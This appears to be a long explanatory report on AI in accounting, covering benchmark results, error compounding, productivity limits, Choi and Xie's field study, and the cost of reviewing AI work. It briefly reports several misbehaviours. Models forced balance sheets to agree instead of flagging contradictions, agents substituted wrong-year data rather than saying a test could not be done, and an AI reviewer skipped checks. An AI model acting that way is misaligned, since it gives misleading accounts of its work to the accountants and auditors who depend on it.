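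Choosing the evidence was a bigger problem. Entries by Gemini 3 Flash, the model that Tumpati and colleagues studied most closely, contained 3,890 citations of the wrong documents, compared with 202 arithmetic errors and 85 wrong choices of account. Telling the model to cite more carefully hardly helped, while removing the irrelevant documents cut the share of wrong citations by 26 points. Irrelevant documents also lowered the accuracy of the balance sheets by 16 to 18 points, but the complexity of the accounting mattered more. Gemini 3 Flash reported 88 per cent of balance sheets correctly for the easiest bundles and none for the hardest.

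In a further experiment, the researchers told models how much their balance sheets differed from the ones their own entries implied, and let them try again. Accuracy rose by 30 to 33 points in three models. But some of the bundles contained contradictions that no honest set of accounts could resolve, and the correct response was to report the problem. After the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correctly identifying these contradictions fell by 52 points. The other two models also did worse, though for one of them the drop could be due to chance. Pressure to make the totals agree seems to have led the models to force a match, which a good reviewer would treat as a serious fault in a junior accountant.

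Huang and colleagues also found that agents were reluctant to leave an item open. One audit test needed transactions from after the year end, which the client had not supplied. Agents sometimes ran the test on transactions from the wrong year instead of recording that they couldn't do it. They also accepted weak evidence, for example by checking customers' payments against the client's own report instead of the bank statement.

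The benchmarks probably understate this weakness. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to ask for clarification or refuse, and Huang and colleagues gave their agents no way to ask a client for anything. These tests therefore don't count the mistakes an agent would make by guessing in cases where an accountant would phone the warehouse.

### How errors build up

A small error rate matters more when each step depends on the one before. If a job has 100 linked steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent (0.99^100).

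| Accuracy of each step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right | All 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic explains most of the difference between Claude Opus 5.5's two audit scores. It got 95.8 per cent of individual checks right. A working paper has about ten checks, so at that rate it would get every check right in about 65 per cent of papers. The actual pass rate for whole papers was 69.2 per cent.

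The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that nobody corrects mistakes, but accounting has many points at which somebody does. If a bank reconciliation and a supplier's statement together catch nine errors in ten before they do harm, they raise the effective accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and 100 steps all succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Many steps also don't depend on each other. If software codes the wholesaler's 1,000 transactions with 99 per cent accuracy, about ten will be wrong, but a miscoded phone bill doesn't cause a mistake in the next invoice. Errors in opening balances are more dangerous, because each month's balances start from the previous month's.

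In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested AI models with a benchmark called AccountingBench. The models had to close a real software company's books each month for a year, and the researchers compared the results with a human accountant's. According to findings quoted in Public Accountant, the best models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month. Later, the models' balances were more than 15 per cent out, or about half a million dollars. Twelve errors of 1 per cent, all in the same direction, would add up to only about 12 per cent, so the models apparently got worse over time. They sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, struggled to correct the mistakes, and eventually stopped trying.

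It is unclear whether today's models could keep a ledger accurate for a whole year. Penrose does not seem to have published a later run with newer models, and each month-end task in the 2026 benchmarks starts from a clean set of files.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate falls much more slowly with task length than it would if errors simply compounded. Tasks that took people ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower, starting from an average of 60 per cent. If a long task were ten short ones in a row, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, the rate would fall to 0.6 per cent. However, their tasks included all the necessary information in the request and limited answers to 700 words, so they did not test how a model's earlier mistakes, such as a wrong ledger entry in February, affect its later work.

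### The price of an error

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) puts a price on each mistake under Brazilian tax law, whereas benchmark scores usually give a missed fraud the same weight as a rounding error. Theodoro and Theodoro generated a year of tax records for invented companies and planted errors in them. Missing an error costs the fine the company could expect to pay. If a company books R$40,000 of personal spending as a business expense, an audit would cost it that amount plus a 75 per cent penalty, and the chance of an audit is 15 per cent. Missing the error therefore costs 1.75 × 0.15 × 40,000 = R$10,500. A false alarm costs R$250 in professional time, so this miss costs as much as 42 false alarms.

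In the first round, neither of the two main AI agents had a lower expected cost than a program that applied fixed rules. The better agent, a Gemini model, found 57.8 per cent of the errors that needed judgement and the same share of those that fixed rules can detect. The rules program caught the rule-detectable errors in 28 of the 30 companies. Routine checking was no easier than judgement for the Gemini agent, partly because it often used up its 60 steps before it reported anything. The agents in this round had access to a file that listed the kinds of planted error, and they had read it in most of the runs that the researchers audited. This leak should only have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they didn't beat the rules program.

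The latest round used 60 new companies with poorly scanned documents. Both sets of rules are ordinary programs, and the fuller set also covers errors that at first seemed to need judgement.

| Method | Average cost per company |
|---|---|
| File the records unchecked | R$26,430 |
| Basic rules | R$12,768 |
| Basic rules, then an AI agent that can see the scans | R$7,458 |
| Fuller rules, with standard text-recognition software | R$4,514 |
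| Fuller rules, then the same AI agent | R$3,835 |
| Fuller rules, with the AI model only transcribing the scans | R$682 |

An agent working after the fuller rules found 9 more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. The average cost was slightly lower with the agent than with the fuller rules alone, but the difference could be chance, and the agent raised the cost in 45 of the 60 companies. The same AI model was most useful when it only read the pages and passed the text to the rules.

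Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because their scoring program failed to confirm 2 of the 123 planted errors, and they have withdrawn earlier claims about the value of letting agents see the scans. They also used a small, cheap model in the latest round, so a leading model might do better. The bigger problem is that the researchers wrote the fuller rules for kinds of error they had planted themselves, while a real company doesn't know in advance which errors its books contain.

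Rules can miss errors when records use wording the programmer didn't anticipate. In one part of the study, the researchers reworded some planted errors after finalizing the rules. The rules missed all 15 errors in which a delivery stamp gave the month as a word, while an AI agent found them all. The agent found only 20 of the other 45 reworded errors. A programmer could write a rule for each new wording, but only after somebody noticed that the old rules missed it.

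## How much more can one accountant do with AI?

An agent that completes an audit working paper in ten minutes instead of five hours is thirty times as fast as the auditor, but it does not let the auditor get thirty times as much done. Somebody still has to plan the audit, meet the client and review the paper, and the time spent on work that AI does not speed up limits the gain.

### The limit set by the rest of the job

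Suppose AI does a share s of the week's work k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Work that used to fill one week now takes (1 − s) + s/k of a week, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which in 1967 described how much faster a computer can run a program by running parts of it in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI.

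Planning teams reported spending 47 per cent of their time on data collection and validation in 2026, which is 18.8 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI made that work five times as fast, it would take 3.8 hours and the whole week's work would take 25. An analyst could then do 1.60 times as much in 40 hours. If the data work took no time at all, the rest of the week's work would still take 21.2 hours, and the analyst could do 1.89 times as much. The table gives these multiples for data work taking 40 to 55 per cent of an analyst's time, the range the surveys support.

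| Share of the week on data work | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 47% | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 55% | 1.38 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Once AI makes the work it covers about five times as fast, raising its share of the work from 47 to 55 per cent adds nearly as much to an accountant's output as making that work 20 times as fast. When the share is small, extra speed hardly matters. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about designing computer chips, gives a case where AI speeds up a fifth of the job. Making that fifth 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and the limit is 1.25 times, however fast AI gets.

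Software sellers usually quote the time saved on a single task, which sounds larger than the gain in overall output. In CPA.com's *2025 AI in Accounting Report* (2025), vendors claim time savings of 30 to 70 per cent on work such as bank reconciliation and transaction coding. If a product saved that much on all of a planning team's data work, the team's output per hour would rise by 16 to 49 per cent.

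### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI speeds up only the data work, but AI can also draft reports. Planning teams spent another 21 per cent of their time in 2026 producing reports and running the process. If AI also made this work five times as fast, s would be 0.68 and the factor would be 2.19. The total gain from AI could therefore exceed the limit for data work alone.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking took four hours for every 40 hours of original work, the factor of 1.60 would fall to 1.38. Even if the AI did the data work instantly, the factor would be only 1.59.

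Redoing failed work can take more time than checking it. Suppose procedural testing takes 54 per cent of the hours on an audit, the rough estimate for small audits in the 1980s, and agents do it 20 times as fast. An auditor could then do 2.05 times as much work in the same hours. Claude Opus 5.5's working papers failed on about 31 per cent of attempts, and if auditors redid those papers by hand, the gain would fall to 1.53 times. That assumes they know which papers failed and have to start each one again. Correcting a nearly finished paper would usually be quicker, but finding out which papers are wrong could add time.

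The measured gain depends on what counts as output. Gustafson's law, a 1988 response to Amdahl's law, is that people can use faster machines to tackle a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Similarly, a planning analyst could spend the 15 hours that AI frees on analysis, increasing the time spent on it from 12.8 hours to 27.8. The company would get the same number of reports each month, so counting reports would show no gain.

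Some accountants have no use for extra capacity. The kitchen equipment wholesaler has only one ledger to close each month, however fast its accountant works. A bookkeeping firm could serve 60 per cent more clients if it could find them. If it found only 20 per cent more, each accountant would need 30 hours a week to serve them.

Saving hours of work also doesn't necessarily finish a job sooner. A close can stall for a week while the accountant waits for a supplier's invoice, and coding the other invoices faster doesn't make it arrive earlier. The hours that Huang and colleagues give for an auditor's working paper exclude time spent waiting for clients and outside confirmations, so comparing them with an agent's few minutes overstates how much earlier an audit would finish.

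### What Choi and Xie measured

The best-known field evidence on practising accountants comes from Choi and Xie's 2026 paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics that quotes the paper at length. The results therefore reflect much weaker AI than the models that now lead the accounting benchmarks.

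Choi and Xie worked with a San Francisco company that sells accounting software. Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* explains that the software connects language models to bookkeeping and reconciliation systems. It reads receipts, invoices and bank statements, suggests an account for each transaction, and attaches a confidence score, its own estimate of how likely the suggestion is to be right. An accountant can accept or change the suggestion. The wholesaler's monthly phone bill would presumably get a high score, and the invoice for "forklift, parts and labour" a low one.

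Nine of the 277 accountants worked for the partner, and nearly all the others used its software, so the sample is not typical of the profession. Even so, only about 38 per cent had made AI part of their work, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, and the average accountant used it a few times a week. Trullion, which also sells accounting software, gives the survey's rates of use by task: 44 per cent for data entry, 44 per cent for administration, 43 per cent for business communication, 27 per cent for quality assurance and 15 per cent for advisory work. These rates are not shares of working time, but they show that accountants mostly used AI for the routine work that Xie calls the laundry.

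The survey asked accountants about their work over three consecutive weeks, including how many clients they saw, how many hours they billed and how they divided their time, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. The table lists the main results.

| Measure | AI users compared with others | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more | Comparison of users with non-users |
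| Billable hours | 21% more | Comparison of users with non-users |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower | Comparison of users with non-users |
| Month-end close | 7.5 days sooner | Comparison of users with non-users |
| Accounts used in the ledger | 12% more | Comparison of users with non-users |
| Sorting transactions into accounts | Faster and more accurate | Pilot experiment with random assignment |

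Reports of the study often misstate the 8.5 figure. Murray, for example, writes that AI users spend 8.5 per cent less time on routine processing. The paper reports an "8.5 percentage point reduction" in the share of the week that the heaviest AI users give to data entry, which it equates with about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. The arithmetic works only if the 8.5 is a share of the whole week, since 8.5 per cent of 40 hours is 3.4 hours. If data entry took 10 hours and fell by 8.5 per cent, the saving would be 51 minutes. The figure also covers only the heaviest AI users, not everyone who has tried AI.

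Accountants spent the saved time talking to clients and doing quality assurance. This is some of the best evidence that accountants move towards more skilled work when they have less data entry, though the shift was modest, at 3.4 hours a week.

The shorter close is a larger change. In the paper, the average close takes two weeks plus 7.6 days, or 21.6 days in total. The blog's author calculates that saving 7.5 days would cut this to 14.1 days, a 35 per cent reduction. The accountants can't have worked 7.5 days less on each set of books, since they saved only about 3.4 hours a week on data entry. Much of the saving must be waiting time, perhaps because software codes transactions as they arrive and accountants find out about missing documents earlier in the month.

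The increase in ledger detail is harder to interpret. A firm that used 50 accounts would use 56 after a 12 per cent rise. Splitting payroll into wages, bonuses and benefits makes the accounts more useful, but putting a few phone bills in the wrong account would also raise the number of accounts in use. Choi and Xie originally planned to examine the quality of accruals and how well the accounts predict cash flow, which would be better tests, but their headline results concern detail and speed.

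### Why 8.5 per cent of the week does not explain 55 per cent more clients

An accountant who frees 8.5 per cent of the week can do about 9 per cent more work (1 / (1 − 0.085) = 1.09). To serve 55 per cent more clients in the same week, an accountant would have to cut the time spent on each client by 35 per cent, equivalent to freeing 14 hours a week.

Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week for 10 clients and spends a quarter of that time on data entry. With AI, data entry falls by 8.5 points to 16.5 per cent of the week, and the number of clients rises to 15.5. If the accountant still works 40 hours, the time spent on other work would have to fall from 3 hours per client to about 2.2.

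| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on data entry | 10 | 6.6 |
| Hours on everything else | 30 | 33.4 |
| Data entry per client | 60 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Everything else per client | 180 minutes | 129 minutes |

Data entry accounts for 34 of the 85 minutes saved on each client, so most of the saving would have to come from other work. Assuming a different initial share of data entry barely changes the drop in time spent on everything else. AI may have helped with this other work too, since over 40 per cent of the accountants used it for administration and for business communication. But a cut of more than a quarter in everything from client calls to final review is a lot to attribute to the AI of early 2025, particularly as the AI users also spent a larger share of their time on communication and quality assurance.

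AI users billed 21 per cent more hours, which could explain part of the gap. Together with the time saved on data entry, the extra hours could account for about 32 per cent more clients (1.09 × 1.21 = 1.32). But the two gains may overlap. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, interpret the extra billable hours as a sign that AI "helps convert previously non-productive time into client-facing work". If firms couldn't bill for some of the time saved on data entry, multiplying the two gains counts that time twice.

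According to CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025), AI users supported 55 per cent more clients per week, but the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. AI users may therefore work on each client's books more often, which would also help them close the books sooner, without necessarily having more clients. For example, suppose two accountants each have 20 clients. In an average week, one works for 10 of them and the other, who uses AI, works for 15.5. Over three weeks, the first works for each client an average of 1.5 times and the second 2.3 times, but both may have worked for all 20 of their clients. The survey doesn't rule out some growth in client lists, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real.

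This affects what the 21 per cent rise in billable hours means for clients. Billable hours per client served each week fell by 22 per cent (1.21 ÷ 1.55 = 0.78). But if the client list stayed the same, total billable hours per client rose by 21 per cent. The first figure suggests that AI lets accountants do the same work more cheaply, and the second that it lets them sell existing clients more service.

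Finally, accountants who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. Suppose AI has no effect, and that half of a group of 200 accountants are busy and serve 15 clients a week, while the other half are quiet and serve 9. The busy accountants have more transactions to code, so they have more reason to try the software. If 60 of them adopt it and only 20 of the quiet ones do, users average 13.5 clients a week and non-users 11, a gap of 23 per cent. Well-run firms with tidy client records are probably also quicker to buy new software and to close the month.

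### The experiment that could settle it

Choi and Xie first registered their project in October 2024 as a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. By April 2025 they had revised the registry entry, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), to rely mainly on data from the partner firm and add a separate experiment. Selection was part of the reason, as "the accounting firms in our study are selecting to use AI". They planned to recruit about 300 accountants, with 50 using AI, 50 working without it and 200 answering surveys. A coin flip would decide who got the AI, and the tasks would include categorising transactions and reconciling accounts.

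The registry entry lists no results. In the paper's pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than the others. Choi and Xie call their analysis of the pilot preliminary. It is good evidence that AI caused an improvement on that one task, the easiest part of the job to automate, but it can't show whether an accountant with AI gets through more clients in an ordinary week.

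Because the partner introduced its software at different firms at different times, researchers can use the firms' records to compare the change at a firm that has just started using it with the change over the same months at firms still waiting. This removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as one always having had better staff. It can't separate the effect of the software from that of a more organised controller hired in the same month. The shorter close and the more detailed ledgers are therefore plausible but unproven effects of AI, and the 55 per cent should not go into any staffing plan.

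### Senior and junior accountants

More experienced accountants got more out of the software. Choi and Xie attribute much of the difference to how people responded to its confidence scores. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Less experienced ones sometimes accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain, and sometimes underused suggestions that were probably right. With the forklift invoice, a senior accountant would be more likely to phone the warehouse, while a junior might leave the cost under repairs.

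Checking too much and checking too little both reduce the gain. Suppose the software suggests accounts for 100 transactions and gives 10 of them low confidence scores. An accountant who spends a minute rechecking every suggestion uses 100 minutes, and may save no time over coding by hand. One who accepts all 100 uses almost no time but leaves the errors in. One who spends five minutes on each of the 10 doubtful suggestions uses 50 minutes and probably catches most of the errors. The third approach depends on reliable scores, because the accountant doesn't check suggestions with high scores.

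Accountants with one standard deviation more experience, a typical gap between accountants, also used AI 6 per cent more for categorising transactions and 3 per cent less for accruals. That looks like good judgement, since accruals were the hardest kind of task for the leading models in the 2026 month-end close test. But the differences are small and may not be due to experience itself, because senior accountants may work for different clients or have more authority to change an entry.

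Even experienced accountants perhaps did not override the software often enough. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie's finding that accountants still tended to follow the AI when it suggested conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction. Yet 62 per cent of accountants in the survey said they were worried about errors in AI output. One reason they hesitate to override AI may be that they worry about how the change will look to an auditor, as Trullion suggests.

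Jenny Ulla, who studies how auditors rely on algorithms, told Gies College of Business (2025) that auditors treated algorithms that learn differently from fixed ones, and that a firm's description of its system can influence how much people rely on it. A firm might therefore be able to change how often its juniors question the software by describing it differently.

### Results from other offices

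Studies with broader samples find smaller savings. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of eleven occupations in Denmark, which found that users of AI chatbots saved about 2.8 per cent of their working hours. That is about 1.1 hours of a 40-hour week, a third of what Choi and Xie found for heavy users of software built into the ledger. Both figures come from people's own estimates. One would expect chatbots to save less time, because a chatbot outside the accounting system can't post an entry.

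Experiments show that the gain depends heavily on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) compared participants who used AI with a control group. On a task that involved understanding documents, the AI users scored 17 per cent higher for quality and took 34 per cent less time. On a data task, they scored 12 per cent lower for quality and saved no significant amount of time. Newer models that can run calculations would probably do better on the data task. But somebody who spends a quarter of the week on documents and saves 34 per cent of that time saves only 8.5 per cent of the week, which happens to match Choi and Xie's figure.

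Accounting firms report savings but rarely give numbers. One contributor to Accounting Today's *Tech spending outpaces people spending as firms adopt AI* says that firms with AI seem to work fewer hours for each client, while firms without it put in about as much effort as before. That would fit the 22 per cent fall in weekly hours per client in Choi and Xie's data, but firms that adopt AI may again differ in other ways.

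A firm that charges by the hour can lose revenue when its work takes fewer hours. If an audit that took 1,000 hours at 150 an hour takes 800, the fee drops from 150,000 to 120,000, and the firm has to raise its rate to 187.50 or sell the client something else to make up the difference. Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026) reports that the largest US firms are working on ways to charge for value and results instead of hours. An accountant's measured productivity may therefore depend on the contract. When hours fall by a fifth, revenue per hour rises by a quarter under a fixed fee but stays the same under hourly billing at an unchanged rate.

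The best evidence that more output can come with worse results is from a study of financial analysts, who research companies and forecast their earnings. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI assistant called Mercury to its platform. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that reports associated with FactSet then drew on more sources, covered more topics and came out sooner. It found no similar change among users of other data providers, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely explanation. On average, however, the analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to others'. The decline was concentrated among analysts who already had the most information to process. The paper's preferred explanation is that AI supplied material faster than analysts could check it and work it into their forecasts.

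## How much work does checking the AI create?

Accountants who hand over data work to AI can end up with more material than they can check, as the financial analysts did. A clerk used to compare each invoice with the order and type in the figures. Now software reads the invoice and proposes an entry, which the clerk checks against the invoice. A consultant at the software company Ramp told an industry showcase that data entry "should really be more of a review process", according to Accounting Today's *With AI doing more work, reviewing becomes paramount*.

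Reviewing AI output isn't always quicker than doing the work yourself. Accountancy Age's *AI isn't replacing accountants… it's creating more work* (2026) reports a survey by Dext in which two-fifths of accountants said they lose 4 to 10 hours a week fixing mistakes by public tools such as ChatGPT. Dext sells specialist software that competes with those tools, so its findings call for caution. But even 4 hours is more than the 3.4 or so that the heaviest AI users in Choi and Xie's survey saved on data entry.

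### When handing a task over saves time

Ignoring errors that the review misses, handing a task to AI saves time if

review time + error rate × repair time < time to do it by hand.

Suppose an accountant takes 10 minutes to code a batch of invoices by hand and 15 minutes to repair a batch that the AI got wrong. If reviewing the AI's work takes 3 minutes per batch and 5 per cent of batches are wrong, the average time is 3 + 0.05 × 15 = 3.75 minutes, well under 10. If review takes 6 minutes and 40 per cent of batches are wrong, the average is 6 + 0.40 × 15 = 12 minutes, so coding by hand would be faster.

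Review time matters as much as accuracy. With a 3-minute review, the AI could get 46 per cent of batches wrong and still save a little time. With a 6-minute review, the limit is 26 per cent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses the same two factors and adds that deeper review takes more effort. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest can mean redoing the calculation, checking outside records or asking a specialist.

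Reviewing an AI's work can take a large part of the time an expert would need to do the task. In OpenAI's GDPval test, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to grade an attempt at it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats the grading time as review time and calculates that GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times as fast if an expert reviewed every attempt. If experts also redid every failed attempt from scratch, the work would be only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the work only about 3.7 times as fast, because an expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each attempt.

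### Errors that the review misses

Suppose the 3-minute review finds only 80 per cent of the errors, and each one it misses takes 600 minutes to correct months later. The 5 per cent case then takes 3 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 15 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 600 = 9.6 minutes, which removes almost all of the saving.

Accountants also make mistakes. If coding by hand leaves an error in one batch in 200, those errors add an expected 3 minutes per batch, bringing the total for hand coding to 13 minutes. A firm therefore needs to know how many errors each method leaves. Chun, DualEntry's finance chief, writes that most vendors of finance AI can't give an error rate because they haven't tested their tools on real accounting work.

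Firms may not know what a missed error costs either. Lijo suggests calculating the cost at which the AI stops being worthwhile. In this example, the AI saves 6.4 minutes a batch before counting missed errors, and leaves errors in an extra 0.5 per cent of batches. The AI is worthwhile as long as a missed error costs less than 6.4 ÷ 0.005 = 1,280 minutes of work, or about 21 hours. A miscoded phone bill costs far less than that, but an error that hides a broken loan condition could cost far more.

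Lijo also works out how long a review should last, treating it as a search. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding one that is there within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The reviewer should stop when another minute of looking no longer pays for itself, which happens when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair).

If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and a missed error wastes 600, reviewing isn't worth the time when fewer than 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 per cent, of drafts contain an error. The best review lasts about 9 minutes when 5 per cent of drafts contain an error, and 19 minutes when 40 per cent do.

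In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold, because the reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk. This assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. If more than about 8.5 per cent of drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of what it is, the review is about 12 minutes shorter, but the total loss, including missed errors, rises by 33.5 minutes a draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold raises the total loss by only 7 minutes.

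### Four ways to check

Reviewing every item is the most obvious method, but the reviewer checks only what the AI has produced. An accountant who compares 100 proposed entries with 100 invoices can find a wrong amount, but not a delivery for which no invoice arrived. Reviewers may also not expect the mistakes AI makes. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, argues that firms designed their reviews to catch human errors such as miscalculation, while AI can also invent a convincing source.

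Many systems send people only the doubtful items. Vic.ai, another vendor at the showcase, said that its software processes half of invoices by itself and that staff need to edit a fifth of the rest. Out of 100 invoices, staff would look at 50 and correct 10. If the software makes a mistake on one of the other 50, only the person who approves the payment is left to notice it. Ghani recommends also checking some of the items that the software matched with high confidence.

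Sampling estimates how often errors occur, but can easily miss rare ones. A random sample of 59 invoices can rule out a 5 per cent error rate, but if 0.5 per cent of invoices are wrong, the sample has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one of them. To show that the error rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85 per cent, a firm would need 352 drafts in a row without an error, all from the same kind of work.

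Finding no errors in a sample is also weak evidence that later months are correct. According to Accounting Today's *AI in the audit room*, a model trained on a firm's past records keeps applying the old pattern after the business changes, until a person notices. If the kitchen equipment wholesaler started leasing forklifts in June, checking a sample from March would not reveal that the software was booking the lease payments as repairs.

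Rules take almost no work to run on every item. The oldest is double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as equal debits and credits in at least two accounts. Software can enforce this by blocking any entry that doesn't balance, a control called forced balancing. But the rule tests only whether the amounts agree with each other. The table shows six possible errors in the wholesaler's books.

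| Error | Do debits equal credits? | Does cash agree with the bank? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of 540 entered as 540 in cash and 450 in rent | No | Yes | The balancing rule |
| Rent of 540 entered as 450 in both accounts | Yes | No | The bank reconciliation |
| New forklift engine recorded as a repair | Yes | Yes | Asking the warehouse |
| Unpaid invoice entered twice | Yes | Yes | A search for duplicates |
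| March electricity left out | Yes | Yes | A comparison with February |
| Payment to an invented supplier | Yes | Yes | Looking for proof of delivery |

The ledger balances in five of the six cases, and four also pass the bank reconciliation. The forklift error makes March profit 2,300 too low, and it can carry through to the balance sheet and the tax return. Balancing is also a poor target to give an AI. Tumpati and colleagues found that models forced a match, so it is safer to send an unbalanced entry to a person.

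A second AI checking the first can notice that an invoice's description doesn't fit the account, which a simple rule can't. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) supports this approach in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), because different models have different strengths and biases. Both models may still miss the same errors. If two checks each catch 80 per cent of errors, 4 per cent get through both when their misses are unrelated, but 20 per cent get through when they miss the same errors.

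Lijo tested one AI's review of another's work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30 per cent of them. The instructions counted each lookup in the filings as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs still contained an error.

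Telling the AI reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the failures came from not looking. The experiment tested only one model, on planted errors, but it suggests that firms should be careful about telling an AI reviewer how reliable the first AI is.

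### How well do people catch AI errors?

Some of the clearest experiments come from outside accounting. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo gives the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
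| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who had some instruction in using the AI worked fastest and gave wrong answers most often. Lijo calculates that using the AI on this task was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers when the suggestion was wrong, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Choi and Xie saw a similar difference between senior and junior accountants, though they did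 not deliberately introduce errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Accounting software that lets users approve an entry with one click but requires a written reason to change it could therefore discourage corrections, even though auditors would want the reason on file.

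*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no over-reliance all gave experts tasks from their own field, and three more studies with such tasks found much weaker over-reliance than the rest. This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers to accountants, but it doesn't explain the radiologists' results, since they were experts doing a familiar task.

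Auditors can also rely too little on good AI-supported advice. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors assessed an aggressive discount rate, the rate a company uses to turn future income into a present value. A specialist told all of them that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had first written about their weakest skills, often digital ones, became defensive. Gies College of Business reports that these auditors gave too little weight to good advice that drew on AI. Auditors who do this may accept an inflated valuation that the AI had helped to identify.

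Reviewing a tool that someone else built seems harder than reviewing your own. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment with 173 auditors in which those who inherited data tests from a colleague had a blind spot that those who built their own did not. Joe Brazel, one of the researchers, calls the difference "fairly dramatic". Most accountants will use AI tools built by a vendor or a central team, which puts them in the same position as the auditors who inherited their tests.

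Errors also get past review at the largest accounting firms. Ghani lists reports by Deloitte's Australian and Canadian firms, EY Canada and KPMG International that contained AI errors, including invented references. Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government department in October 2025, and EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026. These were consulting and research reports, which presumably had a lighter review than audits do. In its summary, the EY report put unused loyalty points at 30 to 50 per cent of a market of more than $200 billion, but later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A reader who compared the two passages would have seen the contradiction.

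Requiring people to check the AI's work is only a partial remedy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory verification can use up scarce time, "become ceremonial", or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. It also distinguishes a fluent explanation from evidence that a reviewer can inspect. For example, a written explanation of why the roof work was a repair does not replace the roofer's invoice.

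### Who signs, and what regulators require

Using AI does not transfer responsibility for the accounts. A company's management is responsible for its financial statements, and the chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company personally certify its reports. An outside auditor signs an opinion on the statements. In the UK the partner in charge signs by name on behalf of the firm, while in the US the firm signs and separately discloses the partner's name.

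Mark Babington of the FRC said that accountability rests with audit partners, not the developers of the AI. "You can't blame it on the box," he said in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* reaches the same conclusion from existing UK standards, under which the firm and the engagement partner remain fully responsible for the quality of the audit.

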